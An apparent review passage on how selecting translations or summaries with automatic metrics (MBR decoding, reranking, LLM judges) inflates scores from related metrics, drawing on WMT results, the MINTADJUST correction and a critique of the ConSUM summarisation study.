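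When COMET was the utility and two components were kept, the COMET score rose by a further 0.2 points and BLEU fell slightly. This looks like the result of removing noise, which should improve selection as measured by COMET, rather than of correcting overfitting. With only four pseudo-references, keeping one component lowered the off-target average for all five utilities.

The filter never helped with BLEU in this test. Soetedjo and colleagues argue that this is because agreement measured by exact word matches doesn't fit into a few components. The largest component accounted for 77% of the variation in the COMET tables but only 48% in the BLEU tables, so removing the other components from the BLEU tables discards useful information along with the noise.

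The best setting also changed with the data. From German to English, the one-component filter had little effect with BLEURT (+0.05, not significant) but worked well with BERTScore (+0.34), where it raised the other five metrics by 0.3 to 0.5 points. A user would have to choose the number of components on separate data, because picking the best test result is itself selection by score.

Soetedjo and colleagues regard the components discarded by the filter as noise for COMET and BLEURT. If these components were mostly harmful, the sentences that lost the most to the filter should have gained the most on the off-target metrics. They checked this, and from English to German the correlations with the off-target average were tiny, between −0.07 and +0.07 across all utilities and settings.

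On XSum with 256 pseudo-references, the filter gave a small but significant gain when the utility was BERTScore and there were two components, raising ROUGE-2 by 0.13 points. It gave another when the utility was ROUGE-1 and there were three components. When the utility was ROUGE-2 or the ROUGE average, the filter lowered the off-target average at every setting.

Two of the paper's examples show that these scores are only loosely tied to factuality. One article reports that Grimsby came back from two goals down to beat Aldershot and stayed third in the table. Ordinary MBR decoding with BERTScore picked a summary that called this Grimsby's "third National League win of the season", which the article doesn't support. The filtered version picked a summary that correctly described the comeback, and all four metrics rose.

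In the other example, a loyalist group in Northern Ireland launches a flag to commemorate the Battle of the Somme. Ordinary MBR decoding with ROUGE-1 picked a summary that places the group in Belfast. The filtered version picked one about reducing the number of paramilitary flags, and all four metrics fell, with ROUGE-1 dropping from 79 to 46. Soetedjo and colleagues count this as a failure of the filter. But the article never mentions Belfast, while the filtered summary's only mistake is to write "number" where the article has "amount". All four metrics compare against the human-written summary, which does mention Belfast, so a detail that isn't in the article raised all four scores.

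## Does evaluating with a different metric solve the problem?

The usual remedy is to select outputs with one metric and evaluate them with another. This works only to the extent that the two metrics make different mistakes. Testing whether they do requires human ratings of the selected outputs, and researchers have collected far more of these for machine translation than for summarisation, so all the experiments in this section are on translation.

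### Metric gains that human raters did not confirm

Kovacs and colleagues sampled 128 translations of each source text from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model. They used one metric at a time to select a translation, then scored the selected translations with many metrics. Experts also marked the errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs.

The automatic scores alone look encouraging. Selecting translations with MetricX, which estimates how many errors a translation contains, cut the MetricX score from 1.58 to 0.66. Scores on related neural metrics also improved, so a researcher who had held out one of those metrics for evaluation would have reported a clear gain.

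The experts generally did not rate outputs selected with a single metric above those from greedy decoding, which uses no metric. In some cases they rated them significantly worse.

In one example, where accuracy depends on the phrase "not yet shipped", two of the metrics scored a fluent but false translation higher than an accurate one. If one of these metrics is used for selection and the other for evaluation, the false translation is selected and then passes the evaluation.

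### Selecting with many metrics at once

Kovacs and colleagues propose changing the selection rather than the evaluation. They rank the candidates under each metric, average each candidate's ranks, and keep the candidate with the best average. Using ranks lets them combine metrics with different scales, such as one that runs from 0 to 1 and one that counts errors. The experts rated translations chosen this way above those chosen with a single metric. But only one expert rated each segment, and all the translations came from one model, so small differences between the methods are uncertain.

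The benefit of averaging ranks depends on which metrics are included. Suppose a false translation ranks first under two related metrics and ninth under an unrelated one, while an accurate translation ranks second under the related metrics and first under the unrelated one. The accurate translation has the better average rank, 1.7 against 3.7. With eight related metrics and one unrelated one, the two translations tie at 1.9, and with nine related metrics the false one has the better average.

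The normal model used earlier to derive the inflation gives a similar result for averaged scores. Selecting from 16 candidates with one metric improved quality by 0.98 standard deviations. If five metrics of the same accuracy have errors that correlate at 0.5, selecting by their average improves quality by 1.15 standard deviations. An unlimited number of such metrics would raise the improvement only to 1.21, because averaging can't remove the part of the error that they all share.

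Using an ensemble of metrics to select outputs also leaves fewer held-out metrics for evaluation. If the ensemble includes all the good metrics, only human evaluation remains trustworthy.

### An earlier success

Human raters had liked MBR decoding better two years before. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2022), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, drew 1,000 samples per sentence from a conventional translation model and tried five utilities. Professional translators marked the errors, counting 1 for most minor errors and 5 for a major one. These are the results from English to German:

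| German text | BLEU | BLEURT v0.1 | BLEURT v0.2 | Errors found by translators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 31.5 | 37.1 | 75.6 | 0.39 |
| Beam search | 34.3 | 26.8 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 23.4 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 25.8 | 71.4 | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 26.4 | 71.6 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | **50.0** | 77.1 | **1.57** |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 43.9 | **79.0** | 1.66 |

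YiSi compares neural representations of words, much as BERTScore does. Both versions of BLEURT led to significantly fewer errors than beam search. In the other direction, from German to English, the translators again found the fewest errors with BLEURT, but the improvement over beam search wasn't significant.

Without the last column of these results, a researcher who selected with BLEURT v0.2 and graded with BLEU would have seen BLEU fall from 34.3 to 25.4 and abandoned a method that worked. BLEU penalises rewording, and even the human translation scored lower on it than beam search. BLEU's errors differ from BLEURT's, but they don't cancel out over many sentences, because they lower the score of any method that moves away from the standard wording.

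Grading with BLEURT v0.1 would have shown the right direction of the effect but exaggerated its size. It scored the translations selected with v0.2 at 43.9 and the human translation at 37.1, although the translators found about four times as many errors in the selected translations as in the human one.

The experts saw an improvement in 2022 but mostly none in 2024, possibly because the earlier gains were largely in fluency. Older translation models often wrote awkward sentences, and a metric like BLEURT could be used to pick out the smoother ones. Gemini already writes fluently, so there is little fluency left to gain from such a metric, and factual errors are harder to detect with it.

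Freitag and colleagues' error counts only partly support this. With BLEURT v0.2, major errors of awkward style fell from 66 to 46, but mistranslations also fell from 70 to 58, omissions from 18 to 7, and terms that didn't suit the context from 151 to 98, so the selected translations were more accurate as well as smoother. A broader version of the explanation fits better, which is that the older model made more errors of every kind, so even a flawed metric had many obvious ones to remove.

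A weaker model doesn't always benefit more, though. Freitag and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model a quarter of the size, and translators rated the results from 0 to 6. MBR decoding raised the BLEURT v0.2 score from 69.7 to 70.5, but the human rating dropped from 4.31 to 3.55. The samples from this model were apparently too poor to serve as candidates or pseudo-references.

### When a sister metric confirms a false gain

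The same study includes a particularly clear case in which evaluating with a different metric did not solve the problem. Freitag and colleagues also reranked the 1,000 samples with the 2020 and 2021 versions of COMET-QE, each among the best quality estimation metrics in its year's competition.

| Method | BLEU | BLEURT v0.1 | COMET-QE 2020 | COMET-QE 2021 | Human rating (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
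| Beam search | 34.3 | 26.8 | 36.0 | 10.9 | 4.47 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 43.9 | 43.4 | 10.8 | **4.67** |
| Reranking with COMET-QE 2020 | 20.1 | 10.2 | **60.6** | 11.9 | 4.05 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE 2021 | 15.2 | −12.4 | 43.5 | **12.8** | 3.44 |

If a researcher had reranked with the 2021 version and evaluated with the 2020 version, the score would have risen from 36.0 to 43.5. That would have looked like independent confirmation, but the human rating fell by a full point. The 2020 version gave the best and worst translations in the table almost the same score.

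BLEURT v0.1 ranked the four methods in the same order as the translators did. Unlike both versions of COMET-QE, it used a human-written translation for comparison. BLEU also gave the bad reranking a lower score, but this is weak evidence that it can tell good translations from bad, because it lowered the score of the good translations too.

Freitag and colleagues found that some of the reranked translations contained crucial errors or were unrelated to the source sentence. They suggest that MBR decoding avoids such translations because these don't resemble the other samples, a safeguard that reranking lacks. Selecting outputs with a source-based factuality metric alone lacks this safeguard too.

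### Distortion in individual sentences

The evidence so far consists of averages over whole test sets. *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, by José Pombal and colleagues, also looks at single sentences. It uses the term metric interference for cases where a metric influences a system's output and the same or a related metric then scores that output. Interference is direct when the metric is used to select among finished outputs, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when it is used to shape the model beforehand, for instance by selecting training data.

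Direct interference did more damage than indirect interference, as they expected. To test the indirect kind, they trained a small Gemma model on 80,000 translation examples, selected from a pool of 10 million either at random or with one of three quality estimation metrics. From English to Chinese, the model trained on examples selected with a given metric scored highest on that metric. This pattern was weak elsewhere. In the other three translation directions, the model trained on examples selected with CometKiwi had the best score in 26 of 27 comparisons, including nearly all of those on the rival metrics. From German to English, training on data selected with MetricX even produced a worse MetricX score than training on random data.

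To test for direct interference, Pombal and colleagues drew 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2, a language model specialised in translation. As a baseline, they compared a large version of Tower-v2 with a smaller one, without using a metric to choose either model's translations. COMET and chrF ranked the two models the same way on more than 70% of the English-to-Chinese sentences. When they compared the smaller model's ordinary output with translations chosen using COMET, agreement fell to about 63%, and in roughly a third of sentences COMET went up while chrF went down. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by nearly two points on average. Between ordinary systems, a difference of that size would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time.

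Grading with a metric that was not used for selection did not remove the distortion. When translations were selected with BLEURT, COMET's scores shifted relative to chrF in much the same way, though less strongly. Human scores from the 2024 competition revealed the same kind of distortion when Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-4, which had not used COMET, with a version of Tower-v2 whose translations were selected with COMET.

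That version of Tower-v2 also provided an unplanned test of the remedy when it took part in WMT24, the 2024 edition of the main annual machine translation competition. The organisers' preliminary ranking relied on MetricX and CometKiwi, neither of which was the selection metric. Tower-v2 still came first by automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs that Pombal and colleagues examined, but human raters disagreed with that ranking.

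### Correcting the compromised score

Since a replacement metric may be biased too, Pombal and colleagues try to repair the original score with a method called MINTADJUST. It works like this:

1. Take translations of the test set from systems that did not use the compromised metric, here COMET.
2. Score them with COMET and with several other metrics. Pombal and colleagues used chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
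3. Train a regression model to predict a translation's COMET score from its other scores. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees.
4. Score the suspect system's translations with the other metrics, and use the prediction in place of the real COMET score.

If a translation selected by COMET scores 90 on COMET, but ordinary translations with similar scores on the other metrics score about 85, the method reports about 85. This removes the effect of errors specific to COMET, but also any real improvement that the other metrics don't measure. The effect of errors that all the metrics share remains, because those errors also raise the scores used for the prediction.

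Pombal and colleagues tested this on the WMT24 data by comparing Tower-v2 with each of the other systems. They used soft pairwise accuracy, which measures whether the metric's scores and the human ratings rank the same system higher with similar statistical confidence. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Evaluation metric | All comparisons | Comparisons with the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
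| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, the selection metric | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | **0.685** |

Most importantly, a researcher who followed the usual advice and switched from COMET to any of the four metrics at the top would have judged Tower-v2 slightly less accurately than with COMET. Switching to chrF would have made the judgement much less accurate. Like BLEU in the earlier study, chrF made different errors but not fewer. In comparisons with the strongest systems, it did far better than the neural metrics from English to Icelandic and far worse from English to Czech and Russian.

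The improvement from MINTADJUST is small. Over all comparisons it equals COMET to three decimal places. Against the strongest systems it gains 0.007 on average, and about 60% of that comes from one language pair, Japanese to Chinese. Its best result, 0.866 over all comparisons, came from a different version, which was trained on all the other competing systems and used only reference-based metrics. That version was the best of 18 on the data used to compare them, so the selection may have inflated its score.

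The method needs several other metrics, and translations of the same test set from at least one system that the optimised metric didn't influence. The evaluator also has to know which metric the suspect system was optimised for, and developers don't always disclose this. The method doesn't need human ratings or an unselected version of the suspect system.

### The 2025 competition

By 2025 the WMT organisers knew that competitors were optimising for their metrics and had broadened their automatic ranking in response. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, combined five scores with equal weights. Three came from the trained metrics CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, and two from the language-model judges GPT-4.1 and Command A, which graded translations without a reference.

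They warned that this would not fully solve the problem, because the trained metrics correlate strongly with each other. The judges were supposed to reduce the bias towards systems that rerank their outputs, but some competitors had used the same judging method to compute the reward when training their systems.

The warning was justified. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower. It was still the best of the systems that met the competition's limits on size and training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best overall, beating the other models in 14 language pairs.

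The separate scores show how the combined ranking went wrong. These are from English to Egyptian Arabic, and higher is better in every column:

| System | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge | Combined rank score (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | **0.658** | **0.388** | **−5.7** | 75.0 | 76.3 | **1.0** |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.267 | −7.6 | **84.5** | **79.5** | 5.6 |

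Shy-hunyuan-MT scored higher than Gemini on all three trained metrics and on the average, but both judges rated Gemini higher. Optimising for trained metrics would produce this pattern, although these scores alone can't establish the cause. The result also shows the weakness of a simple average when several of its metrics are related. Selection by average rank has the same weakness.

### Judges related to the systems they grade

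The judges in that competition were a useful contrast to the trained metrics, but a judge can be related to the system it grades in ways that a trained metric can't. Pombal and colleagues cite 2024 studies by Arjun Panickssery and others, and by Pat Verga and others, which found that language models tend to favour outputs from their own family. Verga's group proposed a panel of judges from different families.

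The WMT25 scores allow a rough check for self-preference, because GPT-4.1 and Command A were both judges and contestants. From English to Czech, GPT-4.1 gave its own translations 89.7 points and Gemini's 91.5, while Command A scored GPT-4.1 slightly higher than Gemini, at 84.2 against 83.8. From English to Egyptian Arabic, both judges scored Gemini higher than GPT-4.1. Command A also rated its own Arabic translations 0.7 points below Claude 4's, while GPT-4.1 rated those two systems equal. Self-preference had no visible effect on these comparisons, but two languages are a small sample, and a real difference in quality could hide a modest bias.

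Selecting outputs with one judge can raise their scores from another, even when the judges come from different model families. Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2 and InstructScore as utilities. Choosing with Prometheus 2 raised the InstructScore result from −6.07 to −5.99, and choosing with InstructScore raised the Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 3.66, even though the specialised metrics fell in both cases. Someone using one judge to check the other would therefore have seen a slight improvement both times. There were no human ratings, so the judges may have been right, but their agreement is weak evidence that they were.

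A newer study suggests that judges are now much better than trained metrics at comparing good translations. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) took about 200 WMT25 paragraphs in each of two language pairs. For each paragraph, they sampled eight translations by different systems and compared each metric's ranking with the human raters' ranking using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

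| Method | English to Chinese | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained metric (CometKiwi-XXL) | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 22.6% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | 23.1% | 30.8% |

(The judges' figures are the better of two settings, with and without reasoning.) For Chinese, CometKiwi-XXL picked the raters' favourite 14% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The low figures are partly due to disagreement among the raters. In the same competition, the correlation between different raters' scores for the same translations was only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.36 for Russian, so no metric could have matched them closely.

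If a held-out metric's errors are completely independent, they cancel out over many texts. But if the metric hardly responds to the differences among good translations, it will still show almost no gain, whether or not there is one.

Using a different metric for evaluation also means that the most accurate judge, the obvious choice for both selection and evaluation, can be used for only one of them. Wu and colleagues used theirs for selection. For WMT26, they generated candidates with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and had Gemini 3.5 Flash choose the winner, so half the candidates came from the judge itself. They reduced bias towards whichever translation came first by showing the judge every pair in both orders, but they did not test whether it favoured its own translations.

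### Which differences between metrics matter

Evaluating with a different version of the same metric barely helps, as the COMET-QE results showed. Using a metric with a different name or developer is not much better. BLEURT comes from Google and COMET from Unbabel, yet selecting outputs with one still distorted the other's scores.

The most likely reason is their training data. BLEURT, COMET, MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi were all trained to predict human ratings of translations, and Pombal and colleagues note that most such metrics use similar data and similar neural networks. If the raters tended to reward fluent text, all of these metrics could have learned to overrate it. No experiment here changes the training data while keeping the architecture fixed, so it is hard to tell whether the data or the architecture is responsible.

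Correlation between metrics can be a misleading measure of how related they are. On the English-to-Chinese test set, COMET had a correlation of 0.75 with BLEURT, 0.67 with chrF and only 0.56 with CometKiwi, the metric most similar to it in design. Judged by correlation, CometKiwi would be a safer metric than chrF for evaluating COMET's selections. Yet selecting with COMET raised the CometKiwi score from 81.2 to 82.0 and lowered the chrF score from 43.2 to 39.8. Correlation over ordinary outputs reflects both shared errors and justified agreement about quality, and only the shared errors matter here.

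Metrics that count matching words or characters work differently from neural metrics and make different errors. *REBEAL* (2026) provides some evidence of this, although it did not study selection. It tested how deliberate errors in the human references changed the ranking of nine translation systems. Swapping names in the references reversed the order of 8 of the 36 pairs of systems under chrF and BERTScore, but of only two or three under xCOMET and MetricX. References in the wrong language had the opposite effect, shifting the trained metrics and leaving chrF almost unchanged. BERTScore is neural but not trained on human ratings, and it failed the name test along with chrF. This suggests that what a metric learned from matters at least as much as whether it uses a neural network.

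However, it isn't enough for the evaluation metric to make different errors from the optimised one, since BLEU and chrF can fall even when the output has improved. A gain is more believable when they rise together with the neural metrics, as they did with the training data selected with CometKiwi, but a fall is hard to interpret.

A different metric helps most when it uses information that the selection metric lacked. Comparison with a human-written reference revealed the bad translations that both versions of COMET-QE had scored highly. MINTADJUST was also more accurate in judging Tower-v2 when all its inputs were reference-based metrics, with accuracy between 0.85 and 0.87. When they were all quality estimation metrics, its accuracy was 0.82, no better than averaging those metrics without correction. But a reference helps only if it is good. At WMT25, the human translations were in the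 top group for only six of 15 language pairs, so closeness to them is an increasingly poor guide to quality among the best systems.

The same reasoning applies to factuality metrics, though these translation results don't show how large the effect is. FENICE and FIZZ have different developers, but both apply an entailment model to the same document. If decoding with one metric selects a summary because the entailment model missed a wrong number, the other metric may well miss it too. A person who reads the document would be a much more independent check.

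## What did the ConSUM summarisation study find?

ConSUM directly tests MBR decoding with a factuality metric in summarisation. Soetedjo and colleagues built it partly because they worried that selecting summaries by a single metric would overfit to that metric and inherit its biases. They therefore selected summaries using both agreement between samples and a check against the source, and evaluated the results with both human judgements and metrics.

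*Toward Factual Summarization through Consensus and Consistency* (2026), an earlier and shorter paper by Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, illustrates the idea with a report that Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket carried six tourists to the edge of space. A source metric gives its top score, 0.99, to a summary saying that Jeff Bezos's firm sent the tourists, although the report never mentions Bezos. That summary's average agreement with the other three is only 0.57, while theirs ranges from 0.80 to 0.82. The summary with the highest combined score is "Rocket carried 6 tourists to space". Agreement helps in cases like this, where the summary with the unsupported detail is the outlier.

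### How the system chooses a summary

The experiments used four models. Three were older summarisers, BART, PEGASUS and T5, with separate versions trained for CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The fourth, an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3, received only a prompt asking for a summary. For each article, the system drew 16 candidates and 64 separate pseudo-references. The older models produced candidates by epsilon sampling and by diverse beam search, which splits the beams into groups and penalises a group for repeating the others' words. Llama-3 produced candidates by nucleus sampling. All four models produced pseudo-references by epsilon sampling.

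The agreement score is the average MENLI score of a candidate against the 64 pseudo-references, with the candidate as the premise. The source score comes from FENICE or FIZZ. ConSUM standardises both scores, then weights agreement at 75% and the source score at 25%. Soetedjo and colleagues compare these two mixtures with MBR decoding alone, FENICE or FIZZ alone, and a baseline of the model's ordinary output without any selection.

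Chen and Eger compared metrics with human ratings of how much of a reference's content a summary covers. For whole systems, the version of *MENLI* that ConSUM uses had a correlation of 0.84 with the ratings, against 0.46 for ROUGE, which explains its appeal. For individual summaries, its correlation was only 0.49, slightly below ROUGE's 0.54. This gives some reason for caution, because ConSUM has to choose between individual summaries.

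MENLI also compares whole summaries, which rarely entail one another. For the unselected epsilon samples on CNN/DailyMail, the entailment model gave an average probability of 4.5% that the human-written summary entailed the sample, 6.6% that it contradicted the sample, and 89% that it did neither.

FENICE and FIZZ are much more alike, as Soetedjo and colleagues acknowledge. Both check a summary's claims against the article with an entailment model, and they differ mainly in that FENICE averages the claims' scores while FIZZ takes the minimum. Neither is very accurate. Yang and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 71.0% for FIZZ. On the same benchmark, Scirè and colleagues report 71.6% for FENICE when GPT-3.5 extracts the claims, and 68.9% with the small T5 extractor that ConSUM uses.

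### The scores behind the dashes

Soetedjo and colleagues took several precautions against circular evaluation. They kept the pseudo-references separate from the candidates, and the reference-based scores in the results compare the chosen summaries with human-written ones not used in selection. The tables show a dash in place of the FENICE score for every system that used FENICE, and in place of the FIZZ score for every system that used FIZZ, so that no metric grades summaries it helped select. Readers can use FIZZ to judge summaries selected with FENICE, and vice versa.

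The shorter paper justifies replacing scores with dashes by saying they would be "certainly the best score if included". That is true when FENICE or FIZZ is the only selection metric, but it isn't guaranteed when the metric has a weight of only 25%, or when MENLI is used to select against pseudo-references and then to grade against a human reference.

Two of the hidden scores can be worked out because Soetedjo and colleagues also report an "oracle" for each metric, the score from always picking the candidate that does best on it. For a metric that checks the summary against the source, this is the same as selecting with the metric alone. With epsilon sampling on CNN/DailyMail, the hidden FIZZ score for selecting with FIZZ alone must therefore be 84.2, against 39.4 for the baseline. Selecting with FENICE, a closely related metric, raised the FIZZ score only to 55.8. Using FIZZ for both selection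 and evaluation would have shown a gain of 45 points, nearly three times the 16-point gain from selecting with FENICE.

The study treats MENLI less strictly. It reports MENLI's entailment and contradiction scores, and a "summarisation" score that combines them. According to an appendix, the summarisation score is the utility. The results table replaces this score with a dash for the system that uses MBR alone, but shows it for both mixtures, where it has three quarters of the weight. FENICE and FIZZ are hidden in the same mixtures, with one quarter of the weight. The other two MENLI scores are shown for every system, although they come from the same entailment model, with the human reference instead of the candidate as the premise.

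The next table shows the Llama-3 results for the mixture of FENICE and MBR. For each metric, it gives the mixture's gain over the baseline as a share of the oracle's gain.

| Metric | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| MENLI summarisation, the utility | 34% | 43% |
| MENLI contradiction | 31% | 51% |
| MENLI entailment | 11% | 18% |
| FIZZ | 11% | 8% |
| UniEval | 11% | 5% |
| BERTScore | 11% | 3% |
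| ROUGE-1 | 8% | 1% |

The metric that dominated selection rose about three times as far as FIZZ on CNN/DailyMail and more than five times as far on XSum. The contradiction score rose with it, which is unsurprising because the utility subtracts contradictions. Some of the extra gain may be a real improvement that the other metrics miss, but these two rows are weak evidence of better factuality. (BERTScore hardly moved, although the version used here also runs on a network trained for entailment.)

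The claim that ConSUM improves factuality depends largely on the visible MENLI scores, which are also used to defend the quality of its summaries. With diverse beam search on XSum, ROUGE-L fell from 34.6 for the baseline to about 30 for both mixtures and for MBR alone. Soetedjo and colleagues reply that the chosen summaries do not diverge from the human ones. They cite improved MENLI scores against the human summaries, but MENLI is also the metric used to choose ConSUM's summaries.

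### Results on FIZZ

FIZZ is a less circular way to judge the systems that used MENLI and FENICE. The last column of this table shows the score that selecting with FIZZ itself would give.

| Dataset and candidates | Baseline | MBR alone | FENICE + MBR | FENICE alone | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, epsilon sampling | 39.4 | 47.3 | 52.4 | **55.8** | 84.2 |
| CNN/DailyMail, diverse beam search | 68.4 | 60.6 | 65.9 | **68.9** | 92.7 |
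| CNN/DailyMail, Llama-3 | 25.0 | 24.7 | 28.5 | **31.1** | 55.7 |
| XSum, epsilon sampling | 16.9 | 26.2 | 27.8 | **28.8** | 51.1 |
| XSum, diverse beam search | 25.1 | 22.9 | 27.5 | **33.2** | 58.2 |
| XSum, Llama-3 | 22.1 | 21.4 | 24.4 | **27.4** | 50.8 |

FENICE alone scored highest in all six settings. Among the selection methods, the mixture came second and MBR alone came last, scoring below the baseline in four settings. Soetedjo and colleagues stress that the mixture beat the baseline, for instance by 13 points with epsilon sampling on CNN/DailyMail, but adding agreement to FENICE always made the result worse by this measure.

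This result doesn't settle whether agreement helps. FENICE and FIZZ probably share errors, so FIZZ may overrate summaries chosen with FENICE, especially those chosen with FENICE alone. The combined method did better in the reverse comparison, where FENICE graded summaries chosen with FIZZ. Adding agreement raised the score significantly in all four settings with the older models, most with epsilon sampling on XSum (from 64.7 to 66.7), but made almost no difference with Llama-3. FENICE is a different metric from both MENLI and FIZZ, so this is the study's best metric evidence that agreement adds something to a source check.

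UniEval is another check on these results, since no system used it for selection. It scores a text using a trained model's answers to yes-or-no questions, and the score reported here covers coherence, fluency and relevance as well as consistency with the source. With epsilon sampling on CNN/DailyMail, the baseline and MBR alone both scored 81.4, the FENICE mixture 83.3 and FENICE alone 85.2. This is the same order as under FIZZ, except that MBR alone tied with the baseline. With diverse beam search, the scores differed by less than a point, and the FENICE mixture scored highest.

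The gains also depend on the quality of the baseline. An epsilon sample is a single random draw, often with errors that selection can remove. The baseline for diverse beam search is a stronger summary, and the other candidates had to use different words from it, which may have made them worse. In a milder form of diverse beam search, with a smaller penalty and fewer candidates for two of the three models, MBR alone lowered the FIZZ score on CNN/DailyMail from 72.8 to 68.7, about half the loss in the main setting. This fits that explanation, but fewer candidates also weaken selection, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

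The significance tests don't resolve these doubts. Soetedjo and colleagues resampled the results 10,000 times and adjusted for comparing each system with three baselines. With thousands of test articles, even a rise in ROUGE-1 from 36.37 to 36.50 counts as significant. The tests show that a difference would probably recur on similar articles, but so would a difference caused by a metric's bias.

In one of ConSUM's XSum examples, a hospital confused the body of Philip Bradbourn, a former member of the European Parliament, with that of Philip Bradburn, and Bradburn was cremated by mistake. From BART's diverse beam search candidates, MBR alone chose the same incorrect summary as both mixtures, which gave a source metric a quarter of the weight. In that summary, staff confuse an MP's body with another man's and send it away to be cremated. The politician was not an MP, and the body cremated by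 mistake was the other man's.

With Llama-3's summaries of the same article, the FENICE mixture did better. The baseline summary wrongly said that Bradbourn's body was cremated against his family's wishes, while the mixture chose a summary that correctly said Bradburn's body was released. FENICE alone also avoided the error. The summary chosen by MBR alone named the right man too, but added that the mistake was discovered when the family asked for a cremation, which the article does not say.

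### MENLI and length

Soetedjo and colleagues looked for biases of this kind by correlating the scores with summary length. They were surprised to find a slight positive correlation between MENLI and length. A possible explanation is that the utility gives higher scores to candidates that cover more.

BART's results with diverse beam search on CNN/DailyMail, which the shorter paper reports separately, fit this account:

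| System | MENLI summarisation | MENLI entailment | FENICE | FIZZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.8 | 3.5 | 98.95 | **66.4** |
| FENICE alone | 4.6 | **5.0** | hidden | 64.2 |
| FIZZ alone | 5.5 | 4.2 | **99.19** | hidden |
| FENICE + MBR | **13.6** | 4.0 | hidden | 61.9 |
| FIZZ + MBR | 11.2 | 4.0 | 99.18 | hidden |
| MBR alone | hidden | 3.4 | 98.64 | 56.6 |

The first column measures how much of the human summary the chosen one covers, and both mixtures raised it. The other three measure whether the human summary or the article supports the chosen summary's claims. MBR alone lowered all three. The text of the shorter paper reports a slight decrease in the scores that check the source, though FIZZ fell by almost ten points. A method that favours coverage would produce this pattern even if it made the summaries no more accurate.

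Length may be only part of the explanation, however. Because FIZZ takes the minimum, it should penalise summaries with more claims. Yet when Soetedjo and colleagues plotted factuality scores against the number of claims in BART's summaries, they found little or no correlation for either FIZZ or FENICE. Their plots cover summaries of many different articles, which could hide an effect among candidates for the same article. The paper reports average lengths by model and decoding method but not by selection method, so these averages don't show whether MBR decoding chose longer summaries.

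The averages over models need care because T5's very short summaries pull up those for diverse beam search with MBR alone. In that setting, T5 scored 76.5 on FIZZ, BART 56.6 and PEGASUS 48.7. T5's summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles averaged only 21 tokens with diverse beam search, compared with 76 for BART's. With epsilon sampling, T5's averaged 89.

### How the weight was chosen

To choose the weight on agreement, Soetedjo and colleagues tried 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They compared these settings by rescaling nine metrics to a common range and averaging them. The main results also report all nine metrics.

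| Weight on agreement | FENICE, CNN/DailyMail | FENICE, XSum | FIZZ, CNN/DailyMail | FIZZ, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **81.1** | 34.7 | 14.2 | 17.4 |
| 25% | 62.3 | **77.8** | 36.9 | 13.2 |
| 50% | 72.6 | 76.0 | 49.8 | 26.9 |
| 75% | **81.1** | 77.5 | **71.1** | 55.0 |
| 100% | 68.9 | 39.7 | 69.7 | **76.2** |

On CNN/DailyMail, FENICE alone tied with the 75% mixture. On XSum, a weight of 25% did best with FENICE, while MBR alone beat every mixture with FIZZ. Soetedjo and colleagues chose 75% as a single setting that did reasonably well on both datasets.

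The set of metrics favoured agreement, because seven of the nine compare a summary with the human-written one. Three of those seven are MENLI scores. Only FENICE and FIZZ check the summary against the article. Counting the two kinds of metric equally could have led to a lower weight on agreement.

According to the shorter paper, the tuning used validation articles, which are separate from the test articles. This keeps the main results from benefiting from a weight that happened to suit particular articles, but they could still benefit from one that suits the errors of particular metrics, because the test uses the same metrics.

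### What people thought of the summaries

Human ratings avoid errors shared between metrics. Soetedjo and colleagues picked 50 CNN/DailyMail test articles at random and used the summaries BART produced with diverse beam search. For each article, three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each of five summaries from 1 to 5 on three qualities, then ranked the five from best to worst, with ties allowed.

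| Summary | Factuality | Informativeness | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FENICE + MBR | **4.87** | 4.30 | **4.73** | **4.63** |
| Baseline | 4.79 | 4.19 | 4.71 | 4.56 |
| FIZZ + MBR | 4.77 | 3.99 | 4.67 | 4.48 |
| MBR alone | 4.74 | **4.31** | 4.66 | 4.57 |
| Human-written | 4.57 | 3.32 | 3.87 | 3.92 |

The mixture with FENICE came first on factuality. This supports the authors' case and conflicts with the FIZZ scores, which had put this mixture below the baseline. MBR alone and the FIZZ mixture came slightly below the baseline. All the differences are small. The lead of 0.08 over the baseline is equivalent to 12 of a system's 150 ratings being one point higher. The paper gives no significance test for the ratings, and a sample of 50 articles is too small to establish such a lead. The baseline was also close to the maximum of 5, which left little room for improvement. XSum,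 where summaries contain more errors, would have been a harder test.

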